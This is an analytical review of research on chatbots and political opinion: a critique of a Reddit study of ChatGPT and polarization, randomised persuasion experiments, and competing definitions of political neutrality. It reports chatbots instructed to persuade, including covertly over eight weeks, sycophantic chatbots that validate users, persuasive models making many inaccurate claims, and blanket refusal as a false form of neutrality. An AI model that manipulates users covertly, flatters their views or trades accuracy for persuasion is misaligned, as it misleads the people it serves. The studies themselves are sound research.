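Each comment's score is based on counts of phrases that one party used more often than the other in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. Scores run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Commenters were classed as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by the average score of their comments from June 1 to December 1, 2021.

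After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 to the left relative to the year before, and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 to the right. The gap therefore grew by 0.0056, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Toxicity and hostility fell. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT pushed the two sides' views apart while making their discussions more civil.

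The first half of that conclusion has a serious problem. The study sorts authors by political leaning using a period that includes all of September to November 2021, which is also the "before" period of the comparison year. Suppose an author with no firm politics complained once about gas prices in October 2021. The study would class that author as conservative. If the author wrote about other things that winter, their score would return to zero, and the study would record this as a conservative becoming less conservative. This effect, called regression to the mean, shrinks the gap in the comparison year but not around ChatGPT's release, when both periods fall long after the sorting period. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the change around the release would then make it look as if ChatGPT had widened the gap.

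As a check, the table uses the published coefficients to show how far the same authors' comments had moved since September–November 2021. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 (authors sorted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
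| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 | −0.0063 |
| December 2022–February 2023 (after ChatGPT) | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | −0.0065 |

The gap shrank as soon as the sorting period ended, a year before ChatGPT's release, and that drop accounts for almost the whole effect. The gap hardly changed afterward and was, if anything, slightly narrower after the release than in the three months before it.

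Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a deviation from the previous year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence. They treat that pattern as seasonal, but it does not appear to be in their own data. In the winter of 2020–21, which they used in one of their checks, the two groups' scores changed by 0.0003 or less. The gap narrowed only in the winter that began as the sorting period ended.

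### Tests at dates when ChatGPT did not exist

The researchers also repeated the analysis with false release dates. If the method works, it should find no effect at any of them. Regression to the mean would instead produce effects that depend on where the sorting period falls.

| Date tested | Part of the comparison inside the sorting period | Regression to the mean predicts | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
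|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual release | Comparison year, before | Groups move apart | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
| One year earlier | Test year, before | Groups move together | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months earlier | Comparison year, after | Groups move together | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| Midterm election, November 8, 2022 | Comparison year, before and after | Little change in the gap | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

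All four results fit the prediction. Wang and colleagues interpret the reversed signs as evidence against a general trend towards polarization on Reddit. That is reasonable within limits, but the method also found effects about as large as the main one at two dates when nobody could have used ChatGPT. These tests therefore strengthen the case that the sorting caused the result.

Other checks in the paper average the comments by author and day or month, drop the most prolific authors, or change the cutoffs between liberal, neutral and conservative. None of them changes the period used to sort authors. Sorting authors only by their comments from before September 2021 would solve the problem directly, and the researchers already have those comments for June to August.

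The effect was also nearly four times as large among less active authors as among active ones, which the paper attributes to heavier use of ChatGPT. Regression to the mean would produce the same difference, because an average of only a few comments measures someone's politics less reliably. It would also produce larger shifts among authors with more extreme initial scores, and the estimated shift was −0.0146 for the most extreme third of liberal-leaning authors but −0.0007 for the most centrist third. Yet in the winter after the release, the comments of that most extreme third actually moved 0.0004 to the right.

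The signs of ChatGPT use have the same weakness. The paper reports that less active authors began to write comments about three words longer, relative to the previous year, but the length of their comments changed by less than 0.2 words around ChatGPT's release. Authors' comments had become shorter a year earlier, probably because the sorting also selected people who had just written long comments, which are more likely to contain one of the partisan phrases. An OpenAI detector from 2019 rated the less active authors' comments slightly more likely to be human after the release than in the months before.

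### What the scores measure

The phrase counts would be a poor measure of opinion even with a better sorting period. The researchers compared their scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers, and the best match explained less than 0.1% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.03). By these scores, conservative-leaning commenters also wrote more comments (3.5 million) than liberal-leaning ones (2.2 million), although r/politics has a reputation for leaning left.

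The paper describes the shift as large enough to move a typical comment into the most partisan 30%. But at least half of all comments score zero or very close to it, so a comment needs only a tiny change in score to rank above them.

Phrase counts can also reflect a reply's topic rather than its opinion. Wang and colleagues found that replies with signs of AI assistance moved further towards the slant of the post they answered, which they attribute to sycophancy. But a conservative who replies to a post about gun violence will probably use the words "gun violence" even while arguing against gun control, which would count as a move to the left in the study. Longer replies have more room for such phrases, and the detector tends to label longer comments as AI-assisted, so length could produce part of the pattern without any sycophancy.

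The labels are doubtful in any case. The study labeled the 30% of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted, so that share reflects the chosen cutoff rather than how many people used ChatGPT. The detector gave the median comment a 16.5% chance of being human-written, even though the sample includes comments from a year before ChatGPT existed.

### Less hostile comments

The evidence on hostility is stronger. Hostility barely changed in the comparison year, but in the winter after ChatGPT's release it fell by 0.0041 among liberal-leaning authors and 0.0045 among conservative-leaning ones. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain a drop in that winter alone.

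The drop is very small, under 0.04 standard deviations. Toxicity fell relative to the year before by about 0.002, from an average of 0.173, and that estimate is very uncertain. The scores also count abuse of anyone, including people on the author's own side, so they do not measure hostility between parties specifically.

ChatGPT may not have caused the fall in hostility either. The three months before its release included the 2022 midterm campaign, while the comparison year had no national election. People may argue less fiercely once an election is over. That would also explain why hostility fell in comments labelled as human, and why it fell more among active commenters, who showed fewer signs of using ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that polite AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the whole forum, but they used false release dates to check only their results on slant,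 not those on hostility. Repeating the analysis around the 2018 midterms, four years before ChatGPT, would show whether hostility on r/politics falls after elections anyway.

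## Randomised experiments on users' opinions

The Reddit study could not separate ChatGPT's influence from everything else that changed over the same months. Researchers can do this in an experiment by assigning people to chatbots at random, so that the groups differ, on average, only in the conversations they have. But researchers choose the subject and usually give the chatbot a goal, and the results depend heavily on that goal. Some have told the chatbot to change people's minds, some have given it a slant without asking it to persuade anyone, and some have built it to bring opponents closer together.

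The studies report effects either in points on an opinion scale or in standard deviations, which compare a shift with the usual variation between people. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about its 58th percentile.

### How persuasion changes the gap

A chatbot can change many people's opinions without making a country more or less divided. Suppose the Left camp averages 30 and the Right camp 70 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right).

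| What people talk to | Left camp | Right camp | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| One chatbot that moves everyone 3 points right | 33 | 73 | 53 | 40 |
| Chatbots that agree with their users and move them 3 points further out | 27 | 73 | 50 | 46 |
| Chatbots that argue against their users and move them 3 points inwards | 33 | 67 | 50 | 34 |
| One right-wing chatbot that moves the Left camp 5 points and the Right camp 1 | 35 | 71 | 53 | 36 |

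The chatbot that moves everyone 3 points right persuades people without polarizing them. The chatbots that agree with their users do polarize them, but the overall average stays at 50, so an experiment that reported only the average would show no effect. In the last row, one-sided persuasion narrows the gap because people who already lean right have less room to move. The effect on the gap therefore depends on who talks to which chatbot, and in an experiment the researchers assign the chatbots.

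### Chatbots told to persuade

Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,000 American adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two, and rated their preference again. The results appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, put the average shift at a couple of points. He considered this small but larger than a video advertisement would produce. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot.

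The researchers found larger shifts among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, a subject on which many voters probably had no firm view. According to Scientific American, many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump voters towards Harris. If every voter talked to the other candidate's chatbot, the two camps would move closer together, but real voters might prefer to talk to their own candidate's.

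*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three larger experiments in the UK, with 76,977 participants. A summary of the version later published in *Science* gives 42,357, so the larger number probably counts some people more than once. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

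People who had a persuasive conversation with the chatbot moved an average of 9.4 points more on a 100-point scale than a control group that had none. Those who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points. That difference matches the last row of the table, in which a chatbot that argues for one side brings its opponents closer to its supporters. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

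The experiments also compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method on commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
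| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness, but less than post-training did. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes identical post-training, the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among models post-trained by their own developers, persuasiveness was not clearly linked to size. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equally large, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

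The reward model was trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports a largest gain of 51% from this kind of training. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot from a small open model.

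Personalization added less than many people had feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the UK result. This may be because a smaller experiment can easily miss an advantage of three points out of 100.

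Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains much of the persuasion. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so other features of fact-heavy answers may have contributed.

The extra claims were often wrong. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points. That combination made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

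These experiments measured stated opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) extended the work to behaviour, using real UK petitions and donations.

### Slanted chatbots without orders to persuade

People are more likely to encounter a slanted chatbot while looking something up than while debating an election. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recreated the first situation with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. They instructed GPT-3.5 to answer as a liberal or a conservative, or left it neutral, and didn't tell participants which version they had. Participants asked about little-known topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve) and the Lacey Act of 1900. About 81% of first messages just asked what the topic was.

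The table compares changes in opinion with the changes among people from the same party who used the neutral version. Positive numbers are shifts in the conservative direction. A value of 1 means that the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high.

| Chatbot's slant | Conservative-backed topics, Democrats | Conservative-backed topics, Republicans | Liberal-backed topics, Democrats | Liberal-backed topics, Republicans |
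|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −0.85 | −0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Conservative | 0.98 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 1.42 |

The three smallest values are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fisher and colleagues attribute this to limited room for further change. On the liberal-backed topics, for instance, the neutral chatbot had already moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, so the liberal chatbot could add little.

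Each row shows what would happen if everyone used the same chatbot. In three of the four comparisons, both parties moved by similar amounts, so the gap between them would hardly change. In the other, the conservative chatbot moved Democrats towards Republicans on conservative-backed topics.

The result is different if Democrats use the liberal chatbot and Republicans use the conservative one. On conservative-backed topics, Democrats move left (−0.85) while Republicans barely move (0.19). On liberal-backed topics, Democrats stay where they are (0.01) while Republicans move right (1.42). The parties end up further apart on both kinds of topic. This is the most direct experimental evidence that chatbots matched to their users' politics could widen the gap between the parties, but it is fairly weak. Each combination of party and chatbot had only about 50 people, the two parties' figures come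 from separate statistical models, and the experiment measured opinions only right after the conversation.

The same people also played the mayor of a city and divided money among four services, and the chatbot commented on their plans. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, so this task was more like taking advice than looking up facts.

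Participants who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who did not. But people who notice a slant may differ from those who don't in other ways too, and an experiment that assigned warnings at random gave a different result. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question conflicted with the consensus among economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants were warned that its training data favoured the other party. If people come to see a chatbot as belonging to the other side, it may become less able to move them towards that side. The experiment did not test whether people would also discount a chatbot that agreed with them.

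Writing tools that suggest how to finish a sentence can also expose people to a slant. According to Fisher and colleagues, some earlier experiments found that such suggestions influenced users, while others found no influence.

### History summaries compared with Wikipedia

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short historical accounts instead of conversing with a model. The accounts covered the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. They came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. All were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely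 conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default summaries 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. This is direct evidence that a model's ordinary slant can affect opinions when nobody has asked it to persuade. The experiment doesn't show which text was closer to neutral, since Wikipedia may also be slanted. The effect was too small to detect among liberal, moderate or conservative readers separately, so the experiment can't show whether the default summaries changed the gap between these groups.

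Summaries with a deliberate liberal slant moved all three groups 0.18 to 0.21 points to the left. Those with a deliberate conservative slant moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right but had no detectable effect on liberals, which would widen the gap between those two groups by about 0.17 points. If liberals had read the liberal version and conservatives the conservative one, the gap would have grown by about 0.38 points, nearly four times the difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia.

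The researchers chose events that few people know much about. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect. He also suggested that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but the experiment can't test that because participants read only two summaries in one sitting.

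### What people learn about politics

People may change their opinions after using a chatbot because they learned something, rather than because the chatbot was slanted. One way to tell is to compare chatbots with the tools people would otherwise use. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19). Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and others used a search engine.

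Luettgau and colleagues estimate that doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.26 on the scale of their statistical model. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. They conclude that the two work equally well, but the range extends well beyond the ±0.05 that they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. It rules out a large difference, but chatbots could still be better than search by up to 0.13, half the size of the whole effect, or worse by up to 0.09.

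People also became more progressive on the subjects they researched, but the shift was similar with chatbots and with search, so it doesn't show that the chatbots' left-leaning slant changed people's views. Search results could have a similar slant, or the facts people found might favour progressive views. *DeliberationBench* (2026) judges such shifts by comparing them with how opinions change in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss policies using balanced information.

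In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither version differed from ordinary GPT-4o in its effect on knowledge, trust or political views. This looks reassuring about sycophancy, but the design could easily miss polarization. A chatbot that strengthens everyone's existing views pushes people in opposite directions, and those shifts can cancel out in an average, as in the arithmetic above. The paper's measure of "extremism" counts people who cross the middle of the scale, so it would miss someone who went from mild to strong agreement.

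### Chatbots built to reduce division

Several research teams have tried to use persuasive chatbots to reduce political polarization. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,035 Americans. Each person first gave their views on gun regulation, energy, the budget deficit and aid to Ukraine. GPT-4o-mini then argued against them on the issue where their view was most extreme. One version was blunt, another acknowledged the user's points, and a third both acknowledged them and asked questions, as a good listener would. A control group chatted about firefighters.

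Across the two experiments, the blunt chatbot made people's positions 0.28 standard deviations less extreme than the control group's, and the listening chatbot 0.27. Each effect is about 0.3 points on a scale where the most extreme position is 5 points from the centre. The chatbot's manner made no difference, so its arguments probably caused the change.

The first experiment also asked people how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them on the issue. After talking to the chatbot that acknowledged their points, people felt about as warm as the firefighter group. After talking to the blunt one, they felt about 0.55 standard deviations colder. Blunt arguments therefore brought people closer on the issue but made them like their opponents less, an effect that measuring only opinions would have missed.

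*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment with chatbots that presented themselves as members of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the user. Chatbots that defied expectations, such as one from the user's own party that disagreed with them, reduced affective polarization without substantially changing users' views on the issue. When a chatbot from the user's own party disagreed, polarization fell mainly because users felt less warm towards their own side. The usual measure of affective polarization falls in that case even if users don't like their opponents any better.

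Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had 811 people discuss US support for Ukraine with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version had instructions to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The other, used by the control group, had instructions to make people feel "validated in their opinions" and more confident in their views. Polarization was about 20 percentage points lower in the first group than in the control group, and the effect persisted a month later. The 20 points therefore measure the difference between a moderating chatbot and a flattering one. Either chatbot could have produced much of that difference, and a third group with no chatbot would have shown how much.

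Walter also had to decide what counted as moderate, and he defined it as keeping support at its current level, a choice he acknowledges is debatable. That definition would build a preference for existing policy into any chatbot that used his method.

His second experiment, on immigration, compared GPT-4o with a written list of arguments and with human persuaders, who earned a dollar if they succeeded. Among 838 people, all three methods moved opinions about 10 points closer to the centre, with no significant difference between them, though people enjoyed the chatbot more. The 10-point figure compares people with their own earlier answers, and the experiment excluded anyone who started at the exact centre, so regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the movement. The comparison between the three methods is more reliable, and it gives no sign that the chatbot was especially persuasive.

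The first experiment increased people's understanding of those who disagreed with them. In the second, the chatbot made opponents' morals seem more like the user's own, but people were no more generous when they divided a dollar with an opponent. Neither experiment much improved how people felt about their opponents.

### Defending or attacking one's own view

Debate teachers often have students argue against their own opinion, hoping to open their minds. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, tested a version of this exercise with 527 American Democrats and Republicans. Most argued for or against their own view with GPT-5.1, which took the opposite side. A group of 58 wrote essays instead.

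People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than those who attacked it, by 0.20 standard deviations. The gap between their ratings of people who agreed with them and people who disagreed also shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more. These results make sense if the chatbot's arguments caused most of the change. It argued fluently against whichever position a person took, so people who attacked their own view heard a case for what they already believed. About 17% of the people who were meant to attack their own view did not manage to argue against it at all.

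Participants who defended their own side against the chatbot changed their positions by 0.43 standard deviations more than those who wrote an essay for it. Their feelings also improved by 0.33 standard deviations more, but with so few essay writers this difference could have been chance. Zhu and colleagues estimate that only 15% of the advantage for feelings came through changes of opinion, which is more evidence that feelings and opinions can change separately.

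In Zhu's study, a combative chatbot did no more harm to feelings than a cooperative one when people defended their own view, unlike in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. All the chatbots ended by commenting on the merits of the user's arguments, which may have softened the combative version.

The effects seem to have been narrow. Opinions on three other issues did not change. When 350 of the participants returned two weeks later, they were asked about people who disagreed with them on a new issue, and the improvement in feelings was gone. The conversation did not make people warmer towards opponents in general, though it may have had a lasting effect on feelings towards opponents on the original issue.

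### Eight weeks with a chatbot

Most participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics. Few people would otherwise spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about immigration, and those who would may already have firm opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this affects the results. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

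After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for 1,422 of the participants. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's view, adding no more than one or two sentences per conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary version. The researchers also assigned 632 of them to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, which about 81% of them answered.

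The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these shifts would have changed about 1% and 21% of votes, respectively, in a ballot on the policy, though the first figure could easily be zero. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations during the eight weeks, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the service.

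Rarity does not explain the whole difference. For people who received at least one persuasive message because of the changed instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The hidden messages were also much shorter, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their opinions did not change more. This is evidence against Karell's suggestion that small effects accumulate, at least on one issue over two months.

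In a separate test, both models changed opinions substantially in a single conversation about basic income, so the weakness of the hidden messages was not due to the models being unpersuasive. Velez and colleagues also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) as finding that Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

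The chatbot also narrowed the gap between supporters and opponents, because it argued against each person's own view. The hidden messages moved opponents of basic income 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters 0.022 away from it, a combined change of about 0.08. The open conversation narrowed the gap by about 0.64. The researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either change lasted.

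The results are a good reason to doubt that a company could quietly convert millions of people to one policy. They are less informative about a general slant, which could appear in any political conversation. Such conversations can be a small part of chatbot use and still reach many voters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, but nearly 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. In the UK, a survey by Luettgau and colleagues found that as many as 13% of eligible voters may have used a chatbot for political information before the 2024 election.

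The experiment also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Users of the persuasive version rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which would discourage a company from offering a chatbot that argues with its customers. A chatbot that agreed with users might be more popular. It also would not need to steer the conversation, since it could wait for users to state an opinion. Influence that widens the gap may therefore face less resistance than the kind that Velez and colleagues tested.

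None of these trials measured what weeks of ordinary chatbot use do to opinions. Everyone in the eight-week experiment used a chatbot, so it could not compare users with non-users. A trial could measure this effect by randomly assigning people to an ordinary chatbot with its memory on, the same chatbot with its memory off, or no chatbot. It would then need to track the positions of people on the left and right separately, along with their feelings about each other, for several months.

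## Which definitions of political neutrality are coherent

A developer who wants a chatbot not to take sides has to decide what that means. People use "neutral" for at least nine standards, and a model that meets one can fail several others.

Suppose people ask a model whether their country should introduce a carbon tax. In this invented example, opinion divides into three camps:

- 70% support the tax.
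- 20% oppose it because they would rather subsidise clean energy.
- 10% oppose it because they believe that human activity is not warming the climate.

The last camp's belief is false, and the science on that point is settled. The camps are at −4, +3 and +8 on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

| Target | Requirement | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | The model gives no answer to political questions | Nobody learns anything, including what is warming the climate |
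| Zero on a left–right scale | The model's answers average 0 | The model could support the tax in 3 of every 7 answers and subsidies in the other 4 |
| The median voter's view | The model takes the position in the middle of the public's range | It always supports the tax |
| Equal space | Each side gets the same amount of text | Half the answer is for the tax and half against |
| Distributional pluralism | The model gives each view as often as the public holds it | 70% of answers support the tax, and 10% deny that people are warming the climate |
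| Overton pluralism | One answer presents every reasonable position | The answer covers the tax and subsidies |
| Adapting to each user | Each user hears their own view | All three camps learn that they are right |
| Like treatment of paired prompts | Requests from opposite sides get equally good help | The model writes equally good essays for and against, or refuses both |
| Being judged fair by both sides | Both sides approve of the answer equally, and as much as possible | The result depends on how people rate the answers |

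### Where the targets conflict

Three definitions of neutrality give different average positions: 0 for scoring zero, −4 for matching the median voter and −1.4 for matching the public. These would be the same if opinion were evenly balanced around zero, but it rarely is. Very different sets of answers can also have the same average, so *POW*, a 2025 study, maps the whole range of views that a model will express, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse.

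Equal space gives supporters of the tax half the text, while space in proportion to opinion gives them 70%. Equal space also depends on how many sides someone counts. If the three camps each get a third, the supporters' share falls from 50% to 33%, and the average position moves from 0.3 to 2.3. Opponents of a popular policy could therefore gain space by presenting themselves as two camps.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) formally defines the two kinds of pluralism. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the people it is meant to represent. It is Overton-pluralistic if its response includes every reasonable answer, regardless of how common each one is.

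That difference matters when developers train a model for Overton pluralism. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model mainly for the fraction of listed perspectives its answer covers. If the list contained all three camps' views, an answer that covered the tax and subsidies would score two-thirds on coverage. So would one that covered subsidies and climate denial but left out the view of 70% of the public.

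A different drawback of distributional pluralism is that someone who asks a question only once gets one view drawn at random. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a small Llama model to match American survey answers. On one question, 53.8% of respondents called more spending on education a top priority, and 3.9% thought it should not happen. A model that matched them perfectly would tell about one user in 25 that it should not happen. Training cut the average mismatch from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. That is useful for simulating a survey, but giving a voter one randomly drawn answer is a poor way to advise them.

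When users disagree, a model cannot both adapt to each of them and give them all the same answer. Adapting to each user also differs from what Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully presents a specified perspective. Someone who asks for the best conservative case against a carbon tax knows what kind of answer to expect. But if they ask only whether the tax is a good idea, they don't know to expect a conservative answer based on an earlier remark.

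### Asking both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's neutrality by people's reactions to it instead of by its text. The definition first rules out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the remaining answers (the Pareto frontier), it selects the one that the two sides approve of most equally.

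They tested this definition on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, using questions adapted from Reddit posts. Participants first stated their own position on an issue. They then read an answer, without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Five models supplied their ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote answers for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The table gives average approval of GPT-5.4's answers, where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree".

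| GPT-5.4's answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side's approval of the balanced answer was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that agreed with it, and the balanced answer came closest to the target on 60% of the issues. This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can accept the same answer about it. Approval of the balanced answer was 0.68, a little short of "agree", though Stray and colleagues describe it as high.

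Equal approval doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. With the scores in the table, a developer who instead maximised average approval across the whole public would choose the balanced answer if 70% of people held the liberal view, the ordinary answer if between about 73% and 81% did, and the answer that argues the liberal side if the share was above that. Under equal approval, the developer would choose the balanced answer even if 95% of people held the liberal view. This protects small minorities, but it could also give half the answer to a fringe position.

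### Passing a test without being neutral

A model can meet some of these targets in ways that nobody would call neutral, most simply by refusing everything. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure adapted from Anthropic's, in which a judge model assessed pairs of passages arguing for and against a position. The judge classed a pair as even-handed if the tested model had helped both sides equally or declined both equally, so a model that never discussed politics would get a perfect score. Under Stray and colleagues' definition, refusal is not on the frontier if both sides would prefer a balanced answer, even if they dislike refusal equally.

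A flattering model can pass the same test by arguing equally hard for whatever each user believes. In the carbon tax example, supporters would get answers at −4 and opponents would get answers averaging +4.7. This 8.7-point gap would be zero if everyone got the same answer. If every member of the public asked once, the model would also meet the target of distributional pluralism, since 70% of its answers would support the tax. The experiment with deliberately slanted chatbots suggests that matching answers to users' politics could push the parties further apart.

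The test fails here because "paired prompts" covers two comparisons. The first compares responses to opposite requests, such as an essay for the tax and an essay against it, which should differ in content but not in quality. The second compares the answers that people with different politics get to the same question, such as whether the tax would reduce emissions. Those answers should be much the same. The flattering model passes the first comparison and fails the second. Neither comparison shows whether an answer given to everyone leans to one side, so a developer would need a separate test for that.

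Even equal approval can be manipulated, because a side can get a more favourable answer by rating every answer lower. Suppose that moving an answer towards a policy's opponents loses as much approval among supporters as it gains among opponents. If the opponents then rate every answer 0.1 lower than before, the equal-approval answer moves towards them until both sides' ratings are 0.05 lower than they were. Stray and colleagues found almost no difference between the sides' ratings of balanced answers, so this was not a serious problem in their study. But they also cite research on the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. A campaign that persuaded one party's voters to distrust chatbots could strengthen that effect on one side only.

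### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be completely neutral, partly because the centre is itself a political position. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same doubt about a future model that scores exactly in the middle of a political compass. This is a strong objection to defining neutrality as a zero score or the median voter's view, because both require the model to hold a position. It is weaker against defining neutrality as explaining several positions and endorsing none, although someone still has to choose which positions to include.

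They also argue that doing nothing favours the stronger side. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the carbon tax, the country still has no carbon tax, which suits the tax's opponents. This is a good reason not to treat refusal as neutral, but it assumes that neutrality means having no effect on the outcome. Stray and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to change minds. In the example, it could not tell the 10% what is warming the climate, because some of them might then support the tax.

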